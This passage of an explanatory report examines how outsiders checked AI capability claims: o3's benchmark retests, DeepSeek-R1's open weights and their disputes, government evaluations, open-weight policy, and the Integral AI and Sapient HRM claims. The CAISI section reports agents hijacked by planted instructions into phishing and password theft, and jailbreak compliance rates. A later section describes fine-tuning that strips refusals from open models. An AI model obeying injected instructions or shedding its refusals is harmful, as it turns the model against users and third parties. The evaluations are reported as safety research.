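Some later evidence counts against the suspicion, though it concerns another model. Epoch AI added a set of harder problems called Tier 4 and tested models on 48 of them. OpenAI had the solutions to 28. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. That is 25% of the hidden problems and 11% of the accessible ones. If access had helped, one would expect a higher rate on the accessible problems. But eight problems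 are too few to rule out chance, and OpenAI may have treated the earlier problems differently.

### The retests of spring 2025

On 18 April, two days after o3's release, Epoch AI reported that the released model scored about 10%, well below the 25.2% that OpenAI had announced. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, scored higher, at 15% to 19%. Epoch AI used 290 problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to most of them, so this was not the airtight test that Glazer had promised.

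ARC Prize published its own retest on 22 April 2025, in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*. The released o3 has low, medium and high settings, which control how much it reasons before answering.

| Version | Setting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 6 samples per task | 75.7% | Test not yet released |
| o3-preview | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | Test not yet released |
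| Released o3 | Low | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3 | Medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3 | High | Too few answers | Too few answers |

At the medium setting, o3 returned no answer for seven of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize marked those as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%, still well below the cheaper run of o3-preview. At the high setting, it answered only 37 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because o3 tended to finish the easier tasks first. With most of the answers missing, the 82% is not enough to tell whether the released model came near the December scores.

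OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. Unlike the text-only o3-preview, it accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Users could not give it as much computing power as o3-preview had used. OpenAI also said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public.

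Wenda Zhou of OpenAI had said in a livestream during release week that the company had optimised o3 for speed and practical use, and that the model's benchmark results might show "disparities" with those from December. The Decoder reported the ARC results under the heading "OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than o3-preview".

### Why the scores fell

ARC Prize used the same 100-task semi-private set both times, so the questions cannot explain the drop on ARC-AGI-1. The remaining possible causes are the change of model, the reduction in computing power and the lack of direct training on ARC tasks. Computing power clearly mattered, since o3-preview gained 11.8 points from its high-compute setting and the released o3 gained 12 points between low and medium. ARC Prize said that every setting of the released model used less computing power than the version it had tested in December. Nobody outside OpenAI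 could run the two models with equal computing power, so nobody could work out how much of the drop came from the change of model.

The two FrontierMath results also differed in other ways. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's December runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a better harness, it may have let the model use more computing power, and it tested on 180 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

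The larger set could account for some of the drop, but probably not all of it. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, and 10% of 290 is 29. If the original 180 were all still in the larger set, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would have scored about 16%. Computing power and the harness could explain much more. OpenAI's lower figure from December was already about 10%, the same as Epoch AI's result, so the gap does not prove that the released model was worse at mathematics. BusinessGhana did not accuse OpenAI of lying, because OpenAI had published that lower figure. But the 25.2% figure, which got the attention, described a setup that customers could not buy.

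The 10% is not a reliable measure of the released o3 either. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records corrections to 123 problems in the main set and the removal of five. Epoch AI had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million per problem. The released o3 now scores 33%, according to Epoch AI's *o3*. That is higher than the 25.2% that caused the dispute, but the corrected problems and larger token limit make the two figures hard to compare.

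The best models have now far surpassed all these scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected main set in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *o4-mini* lists the best ARC-AGI-2 score as 96%, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of its two setups.

### What release could not settle

Once OpenAI released o3, anyone could test it, and within a week two organisations had shown that the headline scores from December did not apply to the released model. They could not check the December scores because OpenAI never made o3-preview, the model that achieved them, available.

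The ARC-AGI-1 result is better supported than the FrontierMath one. ARC Prize ran the test itself on unpublished questions, and it released o3-preview's attempts and the prompts from the expensive setting for others to study. The only evidence that o3 scored above 25% on FrontierMath in December is OpenAI's own report. Epoch AI tested a different model, so the lower score it found neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's figure.

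The release of o3 did not settle Dietterich's question about practice either. The released model had no direct ARC training, but it was also a different model from o3-preview and had less computing power, so its lower score does not show how much the ARC training tasks had helped o3-preview. To measure that, a tester would have needed two copies of o3-preview that differed only in whether OpenAI had trained them on those tasks.

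## DeepSeek-R1: what publishing the weights changed

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3 and three months before the public could use o3. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination, but the company did not claim that R1 had reached it. DeepSeek-AI's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mostly concerns mathematics, coding and science questions whose answers a program can check.

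People still argued about how good R1 was, what it had cost and whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. Anyone could download R1, unlike o3-preview, so outsiders could test for themselves what it could do. They could learn much less from the weights about how DeepSeek had made it.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and six smaller models, which it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from R1, a technique called distillation. It published the code for running the models and a sample of data, but not the full training data.

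The paper also explained the training method, which OpenAI had not done for o3. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model it had built earlier, and gave it questions with known answers. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. A procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the whole group:

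advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers receive a reward of 1 and the other twelve receive 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can change the model. Nobody had to write example solutions for R1-Zero to imitate.

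R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, adding examples of readable reasoning and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that preceded o3. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China. These figures come from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025.

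### What outsiders could check

Anyone with enough hardware could rerun the tests on R1, but they could not rule out that it had been trained on the questions. DeepSeek said it had removed training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test, including about six million in mathematics. It conceded in the *Nature* supplement that this filter misses paraphrases, so benchmarks from before 2024 might be contaminated.

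Researchers began trying to reproduce the training within days of the release. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues used the published method to train a small model on a number puzzle. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, and the computing cost less than $30. Pan's team needed DeepSeek's paper but not its weights. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, needed the weights for its Open-R1 project because it ran copies of R1 on its own machines to generate solutions for a public mathematics dataset.

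The weights also let outsiders correct part of DeepSeek's account. The company had described an "aha moment" in training, when R1-Zero began to stop and reconsider its work, as a sign that reinforcement learning had produced new ways of reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested V3-Base, whose weights were also public, and found that it already reconsidered its work in some answers before this training. The supplement later acknowledged that V3-Base's training data had included a great deal of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning greatly improved R1-Zero's results, but it built on a habit of reconsidering that was already there.

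These projects showed that the method works, but none repeated DeepSeek's full training run. Their results are useful evidence about R1 but do not establish what DeepSeek did.

### The disputes over cost and distillation

R1's release in January 2025 sent the American stock market down sharply, partly because investors thought DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for very little money. The most quoted figure, about $6 million, was the cost of training V3-Base. Turning that model into R1 cost a further $294,000, a figure that became public only in September, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

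The *Nature* supplement shows how DeepSeek arrived at that sum. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek priced the total, about 147,000 chip-hours, at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is correct, but the hours are the company's own figures. The sum covers only those three stages and leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model, salaries and the purchase of chips.

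R1's weights are only a weak check on any of this. An outsider can use them to determine the model's size and estimate the computing power needed to train it on a given amount of text, but only DeepSeek knows how much text it used. An auditor would need the company's computing logs and accounts to verify the training cost.

The distillation dispute was about whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid for competing products. OpenAI said in January that it had seen some evidence of this. In April, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. DeepSeek told the referees for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It admitted that V3-Base had been trained on web pages containing many answers written by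 those models, but said it had not deliberately added any such answers in the final phase of V3-Base's training.

The reproductions made DeepSeek's denial more plausible. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had avoided OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had got good results from the same recipe, so DeepSeek probably would not have needed them. This does not prove the denial, since DeepSeek could have used the examples without needing them.

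DeepSeek's training data and OpenAI's records of who used its API could settle the matter, but neither company has published them. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave DeepSeek no points on its first ten questions about training data, which covered sources such as public datasets, licensed material and human-written examples. The report also found that DeepSeek had not fully explained how it acquired the data used to turn V3 into R1, the step most relevant to OpenAI's accusation.

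Peer review added to the information disclosed in the release. Besides the cost, referees obtained clarifications about the kinds of training data and about safety, and they got DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its methods. He still thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

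Later Chinese models have faced the same accusation. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai did not respond to questions from Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the select committee that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. Investigators can find such accounts in the American companies' records but not in a model's weights.

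### What governments did about the app and the model

Italy's data protection authority acted first, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data its app collected and where the company stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days later the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Within weeks, Australia, Taiwan, Texas and several South Korean ministries had barred DeepSeek from government devices.

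These governments were mainly worried about sensitive information reaching servers in China. Their measures made sense for that purpose but did not depend on any assessment of R1's abilities.

The US government did test the models. In September 2025 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of R1, an updated version called R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1. It compared them with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights and did not use the company's API. Its main findings were:

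- **Performance:** The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** One American model performed about as well as V3.1 on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.
- **Hijacking:** Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
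- **Jailbreaking:** When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- **Censorship:** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates". This political use of the evaluation is a reason to want the tests repeated, and anyone with the hardware can run the public ones on the same weights. The security figures apply to a copy that a company runs itself. DeepSeek adds a separate filter to its own service, so users of its app may have received fewer harmful answers.

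CAISI's earlier finding about cost did not hold for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April and found cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw any results, and V4 Pro did relatively poorly on the unpublished ones.

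| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Unpublished | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |

Familiarity with the public questions could explain this pattern, but so could difficulty, because the two hidden tests are also among the hardest in the set. Researchers cannot tell from the weights which explanation is right.

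CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of how CAISI tests an open-weight model. Its staff downloaded the weights, ran them on CAISI's own servers and confirmed the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, an attack that uses a software flaw.

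The American centre (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Why blocking the app did not recall R1

Italy's order applied to the companies behind the app and had no effect on the copies of R1 already on other people's computers, which send nothing to DeepSeek. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. The full model needs expensive hardware (DeepSeek's instructions are written for 16 H800 chips), but the smallest distilled version runs on a laptop.

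In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a copy of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original evaded or answered with the official Chinese position. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 topics that drew such replies, including the status of Taiwan, and trained the model on some 40,000 prompts. They reported that it reasoned as well as before. Perplexity ran the model on American servers and published its weights too, so DeepSeek could not have withdrawn it even by taking down its own app and deleting every file it had posted.

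R1 1776 did not send its users' data to DeepSeek, so it avoided the problem that concerned the Italian authority. It also dealt with the part of the censorship that is in the weights themselves, which an app ban does not remove. CAISI later measured such censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, which agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

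The freedom to alter a model also makes its copies hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that a company can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The committee compared Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which Congress spent $5 billion removing from American networks. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but a customer service program based on R1 may look like any other.

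### Arguments for and against open weights

The case for open weights as a form of oversight is that outsiders can study a stable copy of the model without relying on the developer. R1 provides good examples. Liu and colleagues corrected DeepSeek's account, Perplexity removed DeepSeek's built-in censorship, and CAISI published unflattering results without asking permission.

The main argument against publishing weights is that users can remove the safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can add filters, monitor requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. None of this works on a downloaded copy, and further training can remove the refusals the model learned. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

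*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) showed how little effort this takes. The researchers used GRPO, the method that trained R1, but rewarded answers for complying with a harmful request. They trained each model on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. This broke down the refusals of 15 open-weight models, including three of the distilled versions of R1. After the training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 93% of the requests in a standard set of harmful ones, up from 13%, although the training prompt mentioned neither violence nor crime.

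The researchers needed the weights for this experiment because training a model means changing its weights. Most 2026 tests of open-weight models could have been done without them. CAISI, for example, could have run its exploit tasks on GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, although any filters there might have affected the results. The Microsoft result supports both sides of the argument over publishing weights, because outsiders discovered a serious weakness by having the weights, and anyone who wants to exploit it needs the same access.

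Supporters of open release reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and existing software. To assess this risk, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to identify a specific threat, examine the existing risk and defences, and then show what the open model changes. By this standard, a model's ability to give instructions that anyone can find in a library is no reason to withhold it. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison, so there was too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

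The test guards well against vague alarm, and R1 probably passed it fairly easily in January 2025, since comparable hosted models were already on sale. It works less well when closed models are far ahead and their developers restrict access to them. The House Homeland Security Committee cited a report by an American developer that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars in computing. An attacker without access to Mythos Preview gains a great deal from such a release, even though a closed model could already do the same.

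Estimates of the gap between open and closed models suggest that this situation will recur. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for hacking skills in July 2026, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed systems before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

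The marginal-risk test also compares each release with whatever is already available. Once one developer has published a capable model, the next can say that a slightly better one adds little risk, and a long series of small steps can lead to a large increase in risk. A developer can take a harmful hosted model offline the same day, but cannot recall published weights if the release turns out to be a mistake.

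As a compromise, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A delay gives defenders some time, but the safeguards Z.ai added can be removed as easily as any others. Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded by publicly warning about open-weight models with such skills. His concern about the risk was reasonable, but OpenAI also sells a competing product.

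Actual harm is harder to document. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Critics of open weights had predicted this sort of case, but counting it as marginal risk would also require knowing whether the attacker could have done the same with other tools.

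### Law and policy in late 2026

The EU's AI Act partly exempts developers of open models from its rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Those rules require developers to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence. Developers who do so must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The official template for that summary covers synthetic data from other AI models, which outsiders wanted to know about in R1's case.

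The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most powerful ones. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. R1 appears to fall below that. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. V3-Base has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1's further training added little. The European Commission can still place a smaller model in the category. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply because it released R1 before the rules began to apply.

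Open release makes some of these duties hard to fulfil. A developer can test a model before publishing it but cannot monitor or update other people's copies afterwards. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the order would not delete copies people already have. A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses a lot of computing power. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a project like R1 1776 would use.

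The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models and told CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by October the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List, an export blacklist, for distillation. Z.ai was already on the list. Listing restricts what American suppliers may sell to the company but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhou described the American response as a mix of bans on government purchases, support for domestic open models and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic.

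The House Homeland Security Committee proposed similar measures in November. It recommended building a competitive American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are in use and penalizing companies that extract capabilities from American models. Hedlin also wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. This would give businesses another choice, but people who want a model without safeguards could still use the Chinese ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only at certain chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

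China's government has encouraged open releases without committing to them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently found the risk of the releases up to that summer acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change its mind, because the state already monitors the internet closely. A cyber threat to China's own interests is, in Webster's view, more likely to do so.

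Chinese developers may also become less open for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such a restriction could apply to future models, but R1 would remain available under its January 2025 licence.

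## Two small companies: one released nothing, the other its code and weights

Two little-known companies made claims about general intelligence in 2025. In June, Sapient Intelligence of Singapore published a very small model, with its code and weights, as a step towards general-purpose reasoning. Outsiders took about ten weeks to confirm that the model worked and to show that the company was largely wrong about why. In December, Integral AI of Tokyo announced what it called the world's first "AGI-capable" model, which it has not released. A year later, no outside test of the model appears to have been published.

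### Integral AI's announcement

Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, both former Google researchers, founded Integral AI in 2021. In its press release, Integral AI set three conditions for AGI:

1. The system must teach itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human intervention.
2. It must learn them without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
3. Learning a skill must take no more energy than a person would use to learn it.

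Tarifi had already given much the same definition eight months earlier, in an interview published in Romero (2025), *How AI startups can compete with the AI giants*. Romero objected that robots and software could already learn new skills. Tarifi replied that they did so by brute force, either by training on huge numbers of examples, which is inefficient, or by letting a robot try every possible movement, which is unsafe. Like ARC Prize, he cared more about how a system learns than about what it can already do.

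The energy condition is unusual among definitions of AGI, and an outsider could measure it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 50 hours of practice use about one kilowatt-hour. A 700-watt AI chip would use that much in less than an hour and a half. But a tester would first have to decide what to count. Including the learner's whole body would raise the human figure about fivefold, and including the energy used to build the model could put almost any system over the limit. Integral AI did not explain its calculation or say how many skills a system must learn to count as general.

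The company offered little evidence that its model met the conditions. It announced an "interactive sandbox" to demonstrate the model and said that robots had acquired new skills in real-world environments without human supervision. It did not name the skills, say how often the robots failed or give any energy measurements. *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, a vendor's blog post that is unreliable on some details, describes three demonstrations: an agent that explores a simulated house and answers questions about it, a program that recognises an image from a few glimpses, and another that learns the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Researchers had built systems of all three kinds before. Even if the demonstrations worked as described, they would cover only a small part of what the company claimed.

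The meaning of "AGI-capable" is also unclear. Integral AI called the model "still in its infancy" and said the company now had to scale it up, so the term may mean only that the model could grow into AGI. If so, the claim is a forecast, and testing today's version would not show whether it is correct.

Few people responded in any depth. Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI’s Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, called Integral AI's announcement "a credible claim" that AGI, or at least its foundation, might have arrived. He hosts a podcast about the future and had just interviewed Tarifi, and he repeated Tarifi's account of the design without testing it. The Blaze's *NO HANDS* mostly restated the press release, though its reporter remarked that the risks the system was supposed to avoid were unclear. RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) opened by sympathising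 with readers who had "AGI fatigue".

The company's later statements do not settle much either. In March 2026 it had 15 employees and had raised about $5.5 million, according to The Star's *Former Google AI researcher sets up AI robotics startup in Tokyo* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. It wanted another $10 million to scale up the model and prepare it for public release. Since 2021 it had helped the car parts maker Denso teach robots by having them observe demonstrations, which does not meet the first condition. Tarifi said the next step was for a person to tell a robot to "make a coffee" and for the robot to teach itself how. That sounds close to what the company had said its robots could already do, although he may have meant harder tasks or spoken instructions.

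Integral AI has also postponed the launch of Genesis, its platform for running such robots. *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* (2025), a February announcement, promised a public launch within the year and invited developers to apply for a private trial. By March 2026 the company was planning the launch for later that year, and there is no public sign that it has happened. Small companies often delay launches, so the postponement is weak evidence about whether the model works. Developers in the private trial or engineers at Denso may know more, but they do not seem to have published anything about it.

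### Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Sapient's researchers (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented their model, HRM, as a "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems", but did not say they had built AGI. They supported their description with scores on ARC-AGI-1, difficult Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, and published the code.

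HRM has 27 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number DeepSeek-R1 uses for each token. It reasons by updating an internal state, a long list of numbers, and turns that into an answer at the end, whereas R1 and o3 write out their reasoning in words. Two small networks update the state, one more slowly than the other. Wang and colleagues took this idea from the brain, where some regions operate more slowly than others.

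1. The fast network, called L, updates its state several times, using the puzzle and the current state of the slow network.
2. The slow network, called H, then updates once, using the result of L's work.
3. L starts again from H's new state. After a fixed number of these cycles, the model reads a complete answer from H.
4. The model also produces a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it goes through the whole process again from where it left off and produces a revised answer.

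Each fast step computes a new *z*<sub>L</sub> from the old *z*<sub>L</sub>, the puzzle and *z*<sub>H</sub>, which stays fixed until L has finished its steps. Wang and colleagues argued that this solves a common problem with networks that run in a loop, whose states soon settle so that further steps change nothing. Each update of H gives L a new problem. The usual ARC settings are two slow updates per pass and two fast updates per slow one, so 16 passes contain 32 slow and 64 fast updates.

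During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the networks. This outer loop of answers and corrections became important later, although Wang and colleagues emphasized the two speeds much more.

They reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. HRM had learned from only about 1,000 examples and no internet text. It also did very well on Sudoku and mazes, where the leading language models they tested solved nothing. After training on Sudoku, H's activity was spread over about three times as many dimensions as L's, and a similar ratio of 2.25 had been measured in the mouse cortex. They suggested that this difference might explain the model's success, but acknowledged that their evidence was only a correlation.

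### ARC Prize's audit

The ARC Prize Foundation checked HRM's ARC results because the model was so popular and unusual. Posts about it had over four million views on X, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The foundation's staff ran the published code on the semi-private tasks, which Sapient had never seen. HRM scored 32% on the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at a cost of $148.50, and 2% on the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or two or three puzzles.

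ARC Prize considered 32% impressive for such a small model. The nine-point drop from the public tasks was on the high side of normal, but a model merely fitted to those tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. The result does weaken one headline comparison, in which Wang and colleagues set HRM's score on the public tasks beside o3-mini's 34.5% on the semi-private ones, taken from ARC Prize's leaderboard. On the semi-private tasks, HRM scored 2.5 points lower than o3-mini. With 100 tasks, that gap could easily be chance, so it is fairer to conclude that the two models did about equally well, which is still remarkable given their sizes.

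Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI company Ndea, then led experiments to find out which part of HRM was responsible. He and his colleagues changed one part of the system at a time. In the most important experiment, they replaced both networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The transformer is the standard design behind language models.

| Change to HRM | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 score |
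|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer in place of H and L | Within about 5 points of HRM, and equal to it with a single pass |
| Two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Doubled |
| Always 16 passes, with no decision about when to stop | A few points lower |
| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks only | 31%, down from 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost unchanged |

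Most of the gain came from the outer loop. The hierarchy that gave the model its name added little, and some of that small advantage may have come from extra computation, since HRM uses more than a transformer with the same number of parameters. The loop also mattered more in training than in use. Training a model to refine its answers over up to 16 passes improved even its first answer. When allowed only one pass in the test, it scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with a single pass.

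Wang and colleagues had also compared HRM with a transformer, and HRM scored more than twice as high. But they had introduced the hierarchy and the adaptive number of passes together, so they could not tell which had helped. When ARC Prize gave the transformer the same loop, most of the difference disappeared.

The audit also found that HRM's generality is limited, because it cannot attempt a puzzle whose identification number was not in its training. In training, it receives each example with the puzzle's number, and its weights adjust until that number is associated with the right rule. In the test, it receives only the number and the new grid, whereas a person attempting an ARC puzzle sees the example pairs and the new grid together. Anyone who wants to use HRM on new puzzles therefore has to train it on their examples first.

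ARC Prize stressed that the correct outputs for the test grids were never in the training data, so HRM had to apply a rule to a grid it had not solved before. Tim Kellogg, a commentator on AI, therefore went too far in concluding from the audit that HRM "mostly just memorized answers" (Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). But HRM had learned most of these rules one puzzle at a time. When ARC Prize staff removed 560 other puzzles from its training, it kept about three quarters of its score. This is weak support for general-purpose reasoning, which should carry over from one problem to the next.

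### The authors' answer and the smaller models

Wang and colleagues discussed the findings with ARC Prize, which thanked them for being responsive and passed on their explanation of the identification numbers. They said they had tried showing the model the examples alongside the new grid. This worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but the numbers worked much better on ARC, where there is little training data. Changing the design would be a difficult engineering job. Their explanation is plausible, though ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. In it, they defend the numbers as a practical choice and do not dispute that the numbers limit the model.

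ARC Prize also published its own code, and other researchers continued the work. In October 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reported that HRM did about as well with H removed and L made twice as deep. This result, from a separate group, agrees with the audit.

ARC Prize's experiments covered only ARC puzzles, so the hierarchy could still be useful for Sudoku or mazes, which need more backtracking. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used Sudoku to test four comparison networks of 25 to 28 million parameters, including a transformer that refines its answer repeatedly but has no hierarchy. That transformer solved 34.4% of 500 unseen puzzles after two rounds of training, but only 9.6% after six. The result of a comparison with HRM could therefore depend heavily on when the researchers stop training.

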